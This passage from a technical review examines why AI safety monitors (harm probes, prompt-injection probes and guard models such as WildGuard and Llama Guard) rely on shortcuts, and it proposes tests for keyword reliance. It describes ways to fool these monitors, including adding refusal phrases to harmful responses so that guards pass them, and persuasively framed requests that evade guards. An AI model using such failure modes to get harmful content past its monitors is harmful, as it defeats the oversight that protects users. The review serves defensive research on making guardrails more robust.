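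Akuzawa and colleagues propose removing only the dataset information that the label doesn't already provide. With four equally large datasets, two malicious and two harmless, full independence would mean that an observer could only guess among all four for any prompt. Under their method, the observer could still narrow the guess to the two datasets that share the prompt's label. They train an encoder so that a dataset classifier's predictions match the frequencies of the datasets within each label. On one synthetic and three real-world datasets, this did better than methods that aim for full independence.

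This is close to conditional erasure. Applying it to Fomin's benchmark would mean comparing AdvBench with HarmBench and Dolly with Enron, but never AdvBench with Dolly. This would preserve the harm label, but the probe might no longer distinguish AdvBench's harmful requests from LLMail's injections.

### Other attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried six other remedies. The table gives the change in average leave-one-dataset-out accuracy for all seven. All used Llama except the last, which used Gemma.

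| Remedy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a dataset classifier | +0.4 points |
| Projection of 16 dataset directions | −1.75 points |
| Weighting samples by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 points |
| Weighting samples by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 points |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing malicious and harmless samples | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| Setting the 22 flagged features to zero | +0.7 points |

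The adversarial method raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA but lowered it by 9 on Mosscap, and Fomin found no setting that both improved the average and gave stable results when repeated. The failure of reweighting is less surprising, because it changes how much each dataset counts in training but every Enron email is still harmless, so recognising Enron still reliably predicts the label.

The flagged features didn't explain the gap either. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features on Llama, average AUC on the mixed datasets only fell from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. Fomin interprets this as other features compensating, so the paper doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

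The way the features were chosen also limits what this test could find. A feature is flagged if it loses at least half its weight when a certain dataset is left out of training. In the run that tests on that dataset, the classifier already relies on the feature much less, so removing it can't change much. Removing it could matter more in the other runs, but the small overall effect is only weak evidence about dataset shortcuts in general.

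### Breaking the link in the training data

Another approach is to add training examples for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, did this for probes that monitor AI agents as they read emails and web pages while carrying out tasks. Such probes are usually trained to distinguish the moment after an agent reads an injection from other moments in the same conversations. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and text length, and nothing from the language model, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on such data.

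Kale and Vishwanath added a harmless counterpart for each attack, taken from the same point in a conversation without the injection. They also added harmless notices formatted like the attacks, and attacks without that formatting. The table shows the median results for six language models, with the type of classifier held fixed.

| Share flagged | Familiar applications, before → after | New applications, before → after |
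|---|---|---|
| Harmless twins | 59% → 17% | 39% → 6% |
| Harmless notices formatted like attacks | 95% → 11% | 81% → 10% |
| Attacks in plain text | 97% → 96% | 89% → 58% |

In familiar applications, the new examples removed most of the false alarms and barely reduced detection. In new applications, false alarms also fell, but the probe's scores were lower overall, so it missed many more plain-text attacks at the same threshold. The probe could learn from the twins exactly which difference mattered, information that a projection fitted to dataset labels lacks.

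### Adding a classification instruction

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) changed what the representation contains rather than removing anything from it. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and ran the probe at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction and generates its normal response, so the user never sees the effect.

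They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, again leaving out one dataset at a time. For each of nine datasets with malicious prompts, AUC measures how well the probe ranks those prompts above a shared pool of harmless ones. The table shows the average change in AUC points (hundredths) from adding different texts.

| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
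| A request to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The malicious-or-benign instruction helped most where the probe had been weak. On Llama, AUC for HarmBench rose from 0.809 to 0.911, while AdvBench, already at 0.983, gained little. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones, except when David and Fomin set the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms. At that threshold, the real labels raised the average detection rate on Llama by 19.6 percentage points, while A and B lowered it by 8.4.

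On Gemma, the added text made the probe's inputs more similar across different attacks. David and Fomin computed the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average malicious one, using all but one of the attack datasets, and tested it on the remaining dataset. AUC rose from 0.74 without added text to about 0.93 with it. Any added text had roughly this effect, including the fact about the ocean. Llama started at 0.93 on this test and still gained the most from the malicious-or-benign instruction, so greater similarity between attacks can't be the full explanation.

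None of this shows that the probe detects harm, and David and Fomin don't claim that it does. The success of A and B shows that the instruction needn't mention malice, but not which property the model uses to sort the prompts. The malicious prompts come from collections of attacks, and the harmless ones largely from ordinary chat. If attacks tend to share a tone, a topic or the use of role play, an instruction that made those traits easier for the probe to detect would also raise AUC on unseen attack datasets.

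Schwarz found that probes on five language models separated AdvBench's harmful requests from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUC of at least 0.996. On 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topics, their AUC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At its original threshold, the Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, they distinguished harmful from harmless requests on all three models tested, so those models' activations contained the information that the original probes did not use.

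## Suppressing the response to refusal phrases in guard models

Most of the edits described so far changed the input to a small classifier, but *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove a shortcut from inside seven working guard models. A guard model can label a harmful response as safe because the response contains refusal language. This shortcut affects how guards judge responses, whereas the keyword reliance that Tasawong and colleagues measured affects how they judge prompts.

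Refusal language is usually good evidence that a response is safe, because a chatbot that declines a harmful request rarely gives harmful help. But it isn't proof, since one response can contain both a refusal and harmful help.

### Refusals in the training data

Feng and colleagues counted the labels in WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, and in GR-Train. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used GR-Train in *GuardReasoner* to train guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

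| Response | Harm label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Safe | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance | Safe | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A classifier that labeled every refusal safe and every compliance harmful would be right for 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. A guard can therefore do well in training without learning to detect harmful content in responses that sound like refusals.

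The zero is partly due to how *WildGuard* defines its labels. Its annotation guide classifies a response that declines a request but fulfils it anyway as compliance. GPT-4 labelled the synthetic responses and was prompted to judge harm only when a response did not refuse. Some of the 8,341 harmful responses may therefore contain refusal language, and the counts can't show how many. There are probably few, because the WildGuard team produced most responses by telling language models either to refuse or to comply, which favors clear examples of each. *CourtGuard* (2026) also found labelling errors in WildGuard, where some responses marked as refusals still give harmful help.

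WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals, which makes the shortcut hard to notice. *UNMASK* (2026) screens a classifier for shortcuts using training examples in which a cue is present but the label contradicts it. Because WildGuardMix has no such examples for refusal phrases, Feng and colleagues had to create test cases by adding these phrases to harmful responses. They used three phrases and the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, the matching test set. They counted a failure when the guard flagged the original response but passed it after they added at least one of the phrases.

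WildGuard failed on 37.7% of the responses with added refusals, but on only 0.7% when the added sentences were not refusals. Two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data failed on 5.6% and 4.9% with added refusals, close to their rates with the other sentences (5.3% and 3.6%). This is consistent with the shortcut coming from the training data, but doesn't prove it. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) also labels refusals as safe by rule. Its data differs in including 5,200 synthetic responses that decline in varied ways, such as by explaining the consequences or offering other help, which may have made any single phrase a weaker clue. Testing this would require training the same model on each dataset separately.

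General-purpose language models can have a similar bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 of them whether a response or a copy with an added apology was safer. The correct answer was a tie, but nine models favored the apologetic copy, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. Guard datasets are therefore probably not the only source of the bias.

### Learning which components to switch off

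Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and neurons, which process each token's vector separately. Every head and neuron adds a contribution to the vector. Feng and colleagues gave each one a gate that multiplies its contribution by 1 (on) or 0 (off), and trained only the gates, not the guard's weights. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had developed this kind of masking in *SafeSeek* to find the parts of a language model responsible for refusals and for hidden backdoors.

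Training normally changes numbers in small steps, but a gate has only two positions. Each gate therefore has an adjustable score t, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a number between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 if σ(t) > 0.5, otherwise 0

A small change in t usually doesn't switch the gate on or off, so the gate alone doesn't show which direction to move t during training. The method therefore uses the on-off gate to compute the guard's output, but updates t using the slope of the smooth function σ(t).

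Any setting of the gates splits the guard into two branches. The retained branch contains the heads and neurons that are on, and the complementary branch contains those that are off. Both share the rest of the model, such as its embeddings. Training gives the branches different targets:

- The retained branch should reproduce the guard's original outputs on 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliances.
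- The complementary branch should reproduce the guard's mistakes on 300 altered harmful responses, where a refusal phrase had changed the verdict to safe. (Qwen3Guard 8B made too few mistakes to supply 300.)

The gates are trained to minimise:

10 × error of the retained branch + error of the complementary branch + 10 × share of components switched off

The last term is a sparsity term, which discourages training from switching off more components than necessary. Feng and colleagues calculate the share switched off separately for heads and neurons, because otherwise the far more numerous neurons would dominate it.

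GuardReasoner needed different targets because adding a phrase to a response changes the guard's written reasoning. Comparing the altered response with the original would mix the mistake with other differences in the reasoning, so Feng and colleagues compared two altered versions of the same response, one that the guard judged correctly and one that it misjudged.

After training, they permanently set the weights of the switched-off components to zero. This removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard. The repaired guard needs no gates or extra computation. Finding each mask took a few hours on a single GPU. Unlike SHIFT, in which a person chose the features to remove, this method uses the training targets to select components, so nobody has to interpret them.

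### Failures before and after the repair

The table gives results on WildGuardTest, which has 282 harmful responses and 1,406 safe ones. Feng and colleagues don't report how many safe responses were flagged, but the number can be calculated from the F1, the recall and the size of the test set. All columns except the first set of failures describe unaltered responses.

| Guard model | Failures caused by refusal phrases | Recall | F1 | Safe responses flagged |
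|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% → 2.9% | 67.4% → 72.0% | 75.9% → 76.3% | 29 → 47 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% → 11.7% | 74.1% → 76.6% | 78.4% → 76.1% | 42 → 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% → 8.5% | 75.5% → 78.0% | 79.3% → 80.6% | 42 → 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% → 0.4% | 64.2% → 77.3% | 66.8% → 65.3% | 79 → 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% → 0.4% | 62.4% → 77.3% | 71.1% → 73.9% | 37 → 90 |
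| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% → 0.4% | 76.6% → 73.4% | 76.3% → 73.4% | 68 → 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% → 0.0% | 81.2% → 82.3% | 79.0% → 79.2% | 69 → 72 |

The mean failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, while mean F1 fell by only 0.30 points. These failure rates are shares of all harmful responses, including those the guards missed from the start. Among the responses the guards originally caught, refusal phrases caused failures in about 23% before the repair and 4.5% after.

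The repair worked least well on GuardReasoner 1B, which still failed on more than one harmful response in ten. This guard's recall on ordinary responses also fell from 82.2% to 77.7% on the Aegis 2.0 test set. Qwen3Guard 0.6B was the only guard to lose recall on WildGuardTest, where it caught 207 unaltered harmful responses instead of 216. But it caught 206 responses both without a phrase and with each of the three phrases, up from 191. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often harmful responses contain refusal language in practice.

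All the masks came from WildGuardMix examples, so the other test sets are a better check of whether the repair generalises. The mean failure rate fell from 20.35% to 4.14% on Aegis 2.0 and from 17.00% to 4.00% on BeaverTails, and mean F1 rose by more than two points on both. The repair also reduced mean failures when the phrases appeared in places the training examples had not covered. The removed components therefore respond to more than one narrow pattern. But each mask came from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with a different random start.

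For WildGuard, Feng and colleagues also tried masking only heads or only neurons. Masking only heads left a failure rate of 16.0%. Masking only neurons gave the lowest failure rate, zero, but did the most damage, cutting recall from 67.4% to 30.1% and F1 from 75.9% to 41.6%.

### More false alarms on safe responses

Mean F1 changed only slightly, but the guards missed fewer harmful responses on average, and all seven flagged more safe ones. The average number of false alarms on WildGuardTest rose from 52 to 81, or from 3.7% to 5.8% of the safe responses. Llama Guard 3 1B's false alarms more than doubled, and its precision fell from about 70% to 56%. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, false alarms rose for six of the seven guards.

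Some increase in false alarms would make sense, because refusal language is often legitimate evidence that a response is safe. Suppose a guard flags any response that scores above 0. A harmful prompt adds 1, harmful help in the response adds 2, and refusal language subtracts 3. A harmful response to a harmful prompt then scores 3, but adding refusal language lowers its score to 0, so the guard passes it. A genuine refusal scores −2. If the repair removes the component that subtracts 3, the guard will flag the harmful response with or without the refusal language, but it will also flag the genuine refusal, which now scores 1. Feng and colleagues don't report what kinds of safe response caused the new false alarms, so it isn't clear whether genuine refusals were among them.

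The training targets may also contribute. The complementary branch is trained to reproduce mistaken "safe" verdicts, and under the objective as Feng and colleagues write it, a branch that called everything safe would do this perfectly. The removed components could therefore include some that correctly push other responses towards "safe".

The repair must do more than make guards flag text more readily, as lowering their thresholds would, because GuardReasoner 8B went from 45 failures to 24 with only two more false alarms, and Qwen3Guard 8B went from 17 to none with three more. The evidence is weaker for the two Llama Guard models, whose recall rose by 13 to 15 points while their false alarms more than doubled. Feng and colleagues don't report a fair comparison, which would lower the original guard's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the repaired one, then count the failures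 of both. They also don't report the effect of removing an equal number of random components, which would be another useful control.

### Removing the use of information but not the information

WildGuard, GuardReasoner and Qwen3Guard also have to report whether a response is a refusal, so concept erasure would have the wrong goal here. It would try to make refusals impossible to predict from the guard's representation. Feng and colleagues deliberately preserved the ability to recognize refusals by including ordinary refusals and compliances in the targets for the retained branch.

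The five guards that also judge whether a response is a refusal mostly kept that ability. Their F1 for recognising refusals changed by at most 2.11 points. Mean recall fell from 98.9% to 96.9%, with the largest drop in WildGuard, from 98.0% to 93.1%. Since these guards still recognise refusals well, the repair must have left that information in place and mainly changed how it affects the harm verdict.

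The guards' harm and refusal verdicts were already partly separate before the repair. When a refusal phrase caused a guard to pass a harmful response, the guard also wrongly labelled the response a refusal in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. This suggests that refusal language can affect the harm verdict without changing the refusal verdict, so an engineer may be able to suppress that effect while preserving the guard's ability to recognize refusals. The separation is incomplete, since the repair also reduced the share of harmful responses that the phrases caused guards to mislabel as refusals, from 25.3% to 7.7%.

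Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured more directly how a model's use of a shortcut differs from the shortcut's presence in its representations. They trained BERT models to rely less on known shortcuts, then used linear probes to see how easily the shortcut information could still be read from the representations. One shortcut in MultiNLI is to assume that the premise implies the hypothesis whenever it contains all the hypothesis's words. Ordinary training gave 38.9% accuracy on examples where this assumption is wrong, and the best debiasing method raised that to 75.3%. Yet the accuracy of a probe for word overlap also rose, from 88.8% to 93.6%, which means the model represented the shortcut more clearly even though it relied on it less.

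Mendelson and Belinkov found the same tendency in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset. The models that resisted a shortcut better also made it easier for a probe to detect. The exception was negation words in MultiNLI. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, but the results still show that detecting a shortcut with a probe after a repair doesn't mean the repair failed, if the repair was meant to change how the model uses the shortcut. Feng and colleagues trained no new probes on their repaired guards, so the effect of masking on the strength of the refusal signal inside the network is unknown.

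Because the information remains in the guard, further training could teach the guard to use it again. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that models recovered a concept during retraining after researchers had pruned the neurons for it. A developer who fine-tuned a repaired guard on WildGuardMix would again expose it to data in which refusals are never labelled harmful. Other components might then learn the shortcut even if the zeroed ones stayed inactive, a possibility Feng and colleagues did not test.

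### New phrasings and words that carry meaning

Feng and colleagues tested the repaired guards only with the three phrases they had used to create the training examples. They had tested the original guards with three more phrases, and GuardReasoner 1B's failure rate rose from 21.7% with the first three to 28.1% with all six. The repaired guards may therefore be more vulnerable than the table suggests. The tests on new datasets don't rule this out, because they used the same three phrases.

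Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, show why guards need to be tested on wording absent from their training. They trained guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response. For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian models, this substantially reduced how often a paraphrase changed the verdict and raised accuracy on BeaverTails by about two percentage points. But it also made both models more likely to flag safe responses rewritten in styles that had not appeared in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Among responses that the guards had confidently called safe, the share with at least one such paraphrase that changed the verdict rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian.

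It is also unclear whether masking would work for topic words such as "bomb". Adding refusal language to a harmful response doesn't change the correct label, but adding or removing a topic word can. Masking had mixed results in an earlier experiment with negation words, which also carry meaning. Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, removed individual weights from BERT classifiers to reduce their reliance on shortcuts. On examples where the premise implied the hypothesis although the hypothesis contained a negation word, the original classifier was right 78.5% of the time. Two masks designed to reduce shortcuts in general lowered this to 75.6% and 74.0%. A mask aimed at clues in the hypothesis raised it only to 79.0%.

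*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained on harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that keep the topic and the dangerous vocabulary but change the intent. Such pairs might be better for finding a mask whose complementary branch reproduces the guard's false alarms on the harmless prompts and whose retained branch classifies both prompts in each pair correctly.

Even with such pairs, a topic word could be harder to handle than a refusal phrase. Most of the guards that Feng and colleagues repaired have separate outputs for refusal and harm, so the repair could weaken the influence of refusal language on the harm output while preserving the refusal output. The word "bomb" affects the harm output both when it contributes to a false alarm and when it helps identify a real threat. If the same heads and neurons produce both effects, no setting of the gates can remove one and keep the other.

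## How to test whether a guardrail has stopped relying on keywords

No published study appears to have erased keyword features from a guard model's representations and then tested its judgement of harm. Feng and colleagues came closest, but they suppressed the effect of refusal phrases in responses, not of words such as "bomb" in prompts. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) used comments from a toxicity dataset, but it erased the concept of religion from a general-purpose model's embeddings.

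Existing methods and an open guard model would be enough to run the missing experiment. WildGuard is a good candidate because its training data is public and its verdicts depend partly on keywords.

### Words, labels and groups

The experimenters could start with words that are more common in the harmful half of WildGuard's training prompts, then keep those with ordinary harmless uses, such as "kill", "shoot", "poison" and "bomb". Function words like "of" are also more common in harmful prompts, but almost every long prompt contains them, so k would barely vary. With a list of 40 words, the experimenters could fit the edits on 30 and use the other ten to test whether the repair extends to new words.

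A program can set k by searching each prompt for the listed words. People should set y by reading the whole prompt against a written policy, without seeing the guard's verdict, because labels can contain the shortcut too. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, traces false correlations between words and labels partly to datasets collected by keyword search and partly to annotators' own leanings. If annotators label every prompt about bombs as harmful, a guard that does the same will score well in the trial.

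The test needs many prompts for each of the four combinations of k and y, including safe prompts with a listed word and harmful prompts without one, which are rare. He and colleagues had few X-rays that showed a chest tube but no collapsed lung, so their conditional eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 examples of tubes. Among patients without a collapsed lung, a linear probe detected tubes slightly better after conditional erasure (AUC 0.651) than after ordinary LEACE (0.608). Estimation error grows with the number of dimensions, so a guard with 4,096 numbers per token would need thousands of prompts in each group. A reasonable plan might be 5,000 per group to fit the edits, 2,000 to train probes and 2,500 for the final test.

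All variants of a prompt should go into the same data split. Otherwise, a guard could do well on the test by recognising a topic from the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart and all their translations.

### The edits to compare

LEACE can provide the marginal eraser. The trial should include one version fitted to a sample with the natural association between words and harm, and another fitted to equal groups. Even with equal groups, LEACE removes only the average of a word's effect in harmful prompts and its effect in safe ones, and the two effects may differ. For example, "kill" might push a harmful prompt's vector towards violence and a safe prompt's vector towards computing.

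The conditional eraser from He and colleagues removes both effects:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. P then projects the result onto the plane spanned by Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁, where c₀ and c₁ are the covariances of x with k among safe and harmful prompts, respectively. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) restores the original scale.

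On the X-rays, the best available probe could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after the conditional version. The trial should therefore also include a nonlinear conditional eraser, adapted from the method of Akbari and colleagues or that of Simai and colleagues.

Saillenfest's method is another nonlinear option. It predicts which concept class a text belongs to, then applies a different transformation to each class so that the results have the same distribution. A wrong prediction sends a text through the wrong transformation, but keywords don't need a prediction because a simple search shows whether a word is present. The published method is marginal, so it too would need a conditional version.

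Component masking would aim to remove the false alarms on safe prompts that contain listed words while keeping the correct verdicts in all four groups. Each edit also needs a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions or components, like the one Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used on BERT.

### Why later layers can rebuild a keyword

WildGuard reads a prompt from left to right and gives its verdict after the last token. Suppose an engineer erases "bomb" from the last token's vector at layer 16. The vector at the position of "bomb" itself still contains the word, so an attention head in layer 17 can copy it back to the last token. The edit must therefore cover every position from the keyword onwards. (Earlier positions can't contain the word, because the model has not read it yet.)

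Even then, linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces, which the next layer can turn back into a signal that a linear classifier detects, according to the survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024). *Amnesic Probing* measured such recovery in BERT by removing part-of-speech information at one layer and training probes on later ones. When the word in question was visible to BERT, removal at any of the first seven layers left later probes only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below their usual accuracy. Recovery isn't inevitable, though, since in one case removal at the second layer kept the accuracy of later probes between 32.7% and 42.1%.

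If the keyword is erased at the last layer, no later layer can reconstruct it. The guard's harm score there is essentially a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, so conditional linear erasure makes the average score of harmful prompts the same with and without the keyword, and does likewise for safe prompts, at least on the data used to fit it. False alarm rates can still differ between safe prompts with and without the keyword if one group's scores are more spread out. Earlier layers can also still use the keyword to interpret the sentence.

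The trial should compare an edit at the last layer, an edit at a middle layer, and the concept scrubbing procedure from *LEACE*, which erases the concept at one layer after another. It should run probes immediately after each edit, at every later layer, and at the position where the guard outputs its classification. A successful edit at layer 16 doesn't prove that the shortcut was there. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes that success at one site does not establish that a network stored the information only there.

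### A guard without the shortcut

The experimenters should first try each edit on a clean guard, as Kumar and colleagues did with RoBERTa. They could make one by training WildGuard's base model on prompts in which the listed words are equally common in harmful and safe examples, then use matched pairs to check that the guard doesn't treat those words as a shortcut.

A good edit should barely change the clean guard's accuracy and should leave its verdicts on prompts without listed words almost identical. A large drop in accuracy means the edit destroys information about harm. Unchanged verdicts are weaker evidence, because an edit that did nothing would also leave them unchanged. The clean guard also provides the reference accuracy for the spuriousness score.

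### Probes for the word within each harm label

Testers should then train new linear and nonlinear probes to predict k, separately for harmful and safe prompts. The prompts used to train and test these probes must not have been used to fit the eraser. After He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of face photographs, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the method guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes had an average AUC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the network that produced the representations, while neural-network probes averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

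Testers also need to run the same probes on the unedited guard, because an edit can make the concept easier to detect. On the X-rays, He and colleagues also tried a method that regresses the representation on the unwanted attribute and subtracts the result. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this method raised a neural network's AUC for detecting tubes by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unedited representations.

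Probes and behavioural tests can give different results. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* found that four existing methods for removing memorised text changed a model's output but left a detectable signature in its activations. Probe results are therefore useful for explaining why an edit worked or failed, but evaluators have to use the guard's verdicts to judge whether the shortcut is gone.

### Matched pairs

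Matched pairs directly test whether the guardrail relies on a keyword. Some pairs replace the keyword but keep the intent, and others keep the keyword but change the intent.

| What changes | First prompt | Second prompt | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | How do I kill a frozen process? | How do I stop a frozen process? | Safe, safe |
| Word | How do I kill my neighbour? | How do I end my neighbour's life? | Harmful, harmful |
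| Intent | How do I kill a frozen process? | How do I kill my neighbour? | Safe, harmful |

The test should count the pairs in which both verdicts are correct. Measuring only whether the verdict changes with the keyword would give a perfect score to a guard that flags everything, even though that guard wrongly flags the harmless prompt in every intent pair.

Any rewording can change a verdict near the threshold, so the word pairs also need a neutral control, such as replacing "frozen" with "stuck". If neutral changes alter 4% of verdicts and keyword changes alter 12%, the keyword probably accounts for about eight percentage points. The test should also report the average change in the harm score, including its sign, because if adding "kill" now lowers the score, the edit to the guardrail has overcorrected.

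The quality of the rewriting limits what matched pairs can show. "End my neighbour's life" is a less common phrase than "kill my neighbour", and the guard might respond to that difference in frequency. Several people should write the pairs, and others should label each prompt without seeing its partner.

### Harmful requests without the listed words, synonyms and other languages

A guard with a keyword shortcut treats the absence of "kill" as a sign of safety, so a successful repair should keep or raise its recall on harmful prompts that contain no listed word. Some of these prompts should use euphemisms and others persuasive framing. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found 366 to 568 persuasively framed harmful requests per chatbot that the chatbot answered and that both Llama Guard 3 and a monitor called Latent Guard let through. Such requests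 are hard for other reasons too, so low recall doesn't by itself show reliance on keywords. The edited guard's recall should be compared with its recall before the edit.

The ten held-back words show whether the edit works on words outside its list. If false alarms fall for "kill" but not for "slay", the edit has removed some vocabulary without correcting how the guard handles violent words. The same is true if false alarms do not fall for translations, such as the Spanish *matar el tiempo* ("to kill time"). Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, warn that edits to English token embeddings would not suppress the same concept in other languages.

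A test needs both safe and harmful prompts in each language. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not safe ones, and it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. A test with only harmful translations would have missed this error and given the model a high score.

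### Groups, unseen datasets and a fixed false alarm rate

Experimenters should report accuracy for each of the four groups and highlight the worst. Because each measurement is noisy, the lowest measured accuracy tends to be below the true lowest. If all four groups have a true accuracy of 90% and 50 test prompts each, the lowest measured accuracy will average around 86%. Experimenters should also choose the best edit on separate validation data, since choosing it by its test results would make it look better than it is.

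At least one dataset should be held out while choosing the words, fitting the edits and setting the thresholds, because leave-one-dataset-out tests have shown that harm probes can transfer badly. A simple classifier that only counts words should be tested on the same held-out data. If it does almost as well as the guardrail, the dataset is too easy to show whether the guardrail still relies on keywords. A guardrail can also fail on a new dataset because the data contains a new type of harm or was labelled under a different policy.

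The experimenters can set each version of the guard's threshold so that it flags the same share of safe validation prompts, say 5%, and then compare recall on the test prompts. This distinguishes a real improvement from a shift in threshold. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* reached the conclusion in its title by comparing monitors at the same false alarm rate.

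The safe validation prompts must include many that contain listed words. A threshold set on ordinary chat could give a 5% false alarm rate overall but a 30% rate on questions about killing computer processes. Recall at a fixed false alarm rate measures how well the guard separates harmful prompts from safe ones, but not which features it uses, so it can't replace the matched pairs.

### Recovery after further training

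Developers often train their models further, which could restore the shortcut. Suslik and colleagues tested whether further training restores erased knowledge. They erased 18 topics, such as Harry Potter, from two language models, then trained the models on a few paragraphs about each topic and tested them with four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 84.4%. Chance is 25%. RMU and CRISP are existing erasure methods that leave the token embeddings untouched.

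| Method | After erasure | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with embedding edits | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with embedding edits | 26.9% | 52% |

RMU alone seemed to remove the knowledge completely, but a little training brought most of it back. Editing the embeddings as well made recovery much harder. The edits were also fairly precise. After the topic of Harry Potter was erased from Gemma 2 2B, the model could still identify Prince Harry.

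Editing a guard model's embedding of "bomb" may prevent the keyword shortcut from returning, because that embedding supplies the word to every later layer. But the guard also depends on the embedding to recognise a request for a bomb, so the edit could impair its judgement of harm.

Testers should train each repaired guard further on WildGuard's original data and repeat the matched pairs every few hundred steps. They should give a clean guard the same training, because any model could learn the shortcut from this data. If the shortcut returns faster in the repaired guard than it develops in the clean one, traces of it probably survived the edit. That would show that the repair is fragile, but not that the guard was using the keyword before the extra training.

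### Simpler repairs and paired training

Erasure is worth its complexity only if it works better than simpler repairs. Deleting the listed words from the prompt and subtracting the score of a shuffled copy of the prompt both require no training. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes other repairs, including data filters that weakened the correlation between listed words and the toxic label, and a training penalty on the attention a classifier gives to identity terms.

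The strongest competing method is probably training on paired counterfactuals, which are harmful and harmless prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* built two guards this way, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. It started from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful one, a language model wrote harmful prompts and harmless twins. A harmful prompt about arson might mention an accelerant and an ignition point, and its twin might use the same terms to ask about fire investigation. Each twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or medicine.

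The same disguises, including role play and encoded text, appear on both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the disguise doesn't reveal the label. The source data contains 155,769 harmless twins. The final dataset has 1,259,451 prompts in 46 languages. Of these prompts, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17.2% are ordinary.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts, alongside three of the eight guards in the comparison.

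| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B | WildGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7% | 87.4% | 74.1% | 68.8% | 72.1% |
| Aegis | 86.7% | 88.0% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 86.1% | 80.7% |
| ToxicChat | 83.5% | 84.5% | 71.5% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
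| HarmBench | 98.7% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 100% | 98.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9% | 96.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Average | 90.9% | 92.1% | 87.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% |

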